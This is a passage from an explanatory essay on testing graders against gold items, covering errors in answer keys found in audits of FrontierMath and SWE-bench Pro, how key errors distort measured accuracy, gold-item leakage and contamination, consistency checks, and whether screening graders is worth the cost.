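A gold item's "known" answer is often some expert's opinion, and even careful experts make many mistakes on hard material.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Some of these errors may have been in a problem's wording rather than its answer, but either kind can make a correct solution look wrong.

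OpenAI found similar problems in July 2026 when it audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether AI systems can write working code. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A closer AI-assisted review marked 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and engineers marked 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not catch broken tasks that the filter missed. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

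Some of the tests were too strict and rejected working code, while others checked too little and passed incomplete code. An organiser who used these tests as an answer key would mark down a grader who had correctly accepted the working code or rejected the incomplete code.

Even random errors in the key make graders much harder to tell apart. If a share f of the keys give the wrong verdict, a grader with accuracy p will appear to be right

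p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

of the time. The table applies this to the 90% and 85% graders.

| Wrong keys | 90% grader's score | 85% grader's score | Gold items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 350 |
| 10% | 82% | 78% | 800 |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 1,770 |
| 30% | 66% | 64% | 4,550 |

Errors in answer keys are seldom random. If the person who wrote the key held a common misconception, graders who share it will score higher than those who recognize it as wrong, and selecting the top scorers would then increase shared error. Keys based on majority votes carry this risk too. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers' accuracy over time, counted an answer as correct if most other workers judged it true.

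Skilled graders can help to repair the key, though. Suppose that 10% of the keys are wrong and that three independent 90% graders all disagree with one of them. The odds that the key is at fault are

(0.10 × 0.9³) / (0.90 × 0.1³) = 81 to 1.

If one item in fifty misleads all three graders, the odds fall to about 4 to 1, which is still good reason to recheck the key. An organiser who makes these checks before scoring anyone can make the premise about outcomes hold. It would be unwise to assume that a key to difficult technical material is right because an expert wrote it.

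### Used gold items and answers without a key

Nobody could have memorised the outcome of an ACE question, but an organiser who reuses gold items risks graders recognising them, looking them up or telling each other. If a grader who is normally right 80% of the time recognises half of the gold items and gets all of those right, her score will be

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

AI developers have a related problem with benchmarks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending an earlier set of coding tasks partly because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning its tasks had leaked into models' training data. For grading, the remedy is to retire old gold items and keep checking new answers in full. If one item in ten is gold, a grader who judges 1,000 answers a month uses up 100 gold items, so a stock of 300 lasts three months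 without repeats.

A good record on gold items is also not direct evidence that a grader can answer questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a research plan is promising. A grader who reliably spots false quotations might judge research poorly, and no outcome would reveal it.

Mellers and colleagues discuss checking whether people give similar judgements about similar cases as a partial substitute. In one study they describe, 27 family doctors estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. For the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points 13% of the time. An organiser could use repeated items to identify and remove graders this erratic. Another option is to measure how well graders agree with their peers. In a study of 175 forecasters cited by Atanasov and Himmelstein, peer agreement was slightly better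 at identifying poor performers than strong ones. Both methods can expose careless graders, but graders who are consistent and agree with their peers can still be wrong.

### Whether finding the best graders pays

The organisation in the earlier example has 9,700 answers that it cannot check in full. Having three graders judge each answer would take 29,100 verdicts. Testing 300 candidates on 350 gold items each would take 105,000 verdicts, more than three times as many as the grading itself.

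Testing in two stages takes much less work. If 40 candidates judge 50 items each and the best ten judge another 250 each, the test takes 4,500 verdicts. The full checks that create gold items may take more work than this, but the organisation can also use them to measure how often the AI is right.

Even a cheap test may not be worth running if the candidates are all about equally good. In the example with 30 stronger and 270 weaker candidates, the average accuracy is 85.5%. The 17 or so people who score at least 92 on the 100-item test would average about 88%. If everyone errs independently, majority votes would be right this often:

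| Panel | Accuracy | Extra verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Three unselected graders | 94% | none |
| Three selected graders | 96% | 30,000 for the test |
| Five unselected graders | 98% | 19,400 for two more graders per answer |

Skipping the test and hiring more people is both cheaper and more accurate here. The selected panel would be the better choice over several jobs of this size only if its members were much better than the rest, or if they avoided errors that most graders share. The people skilled at detecting AI writing in Russell and colleagues' study were that much better than the non-experts.

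An organiser can find out which situation applies by giving 20 candidates the same 100 gold items. If they average 85%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. A spread near that suggests the candidates hardly differ in skill and the money is better spent on more graders or more full checks. If the spread is 8 or 10 points, some candidates are much better than others, and a longer test of the top few is probably worthwhile.
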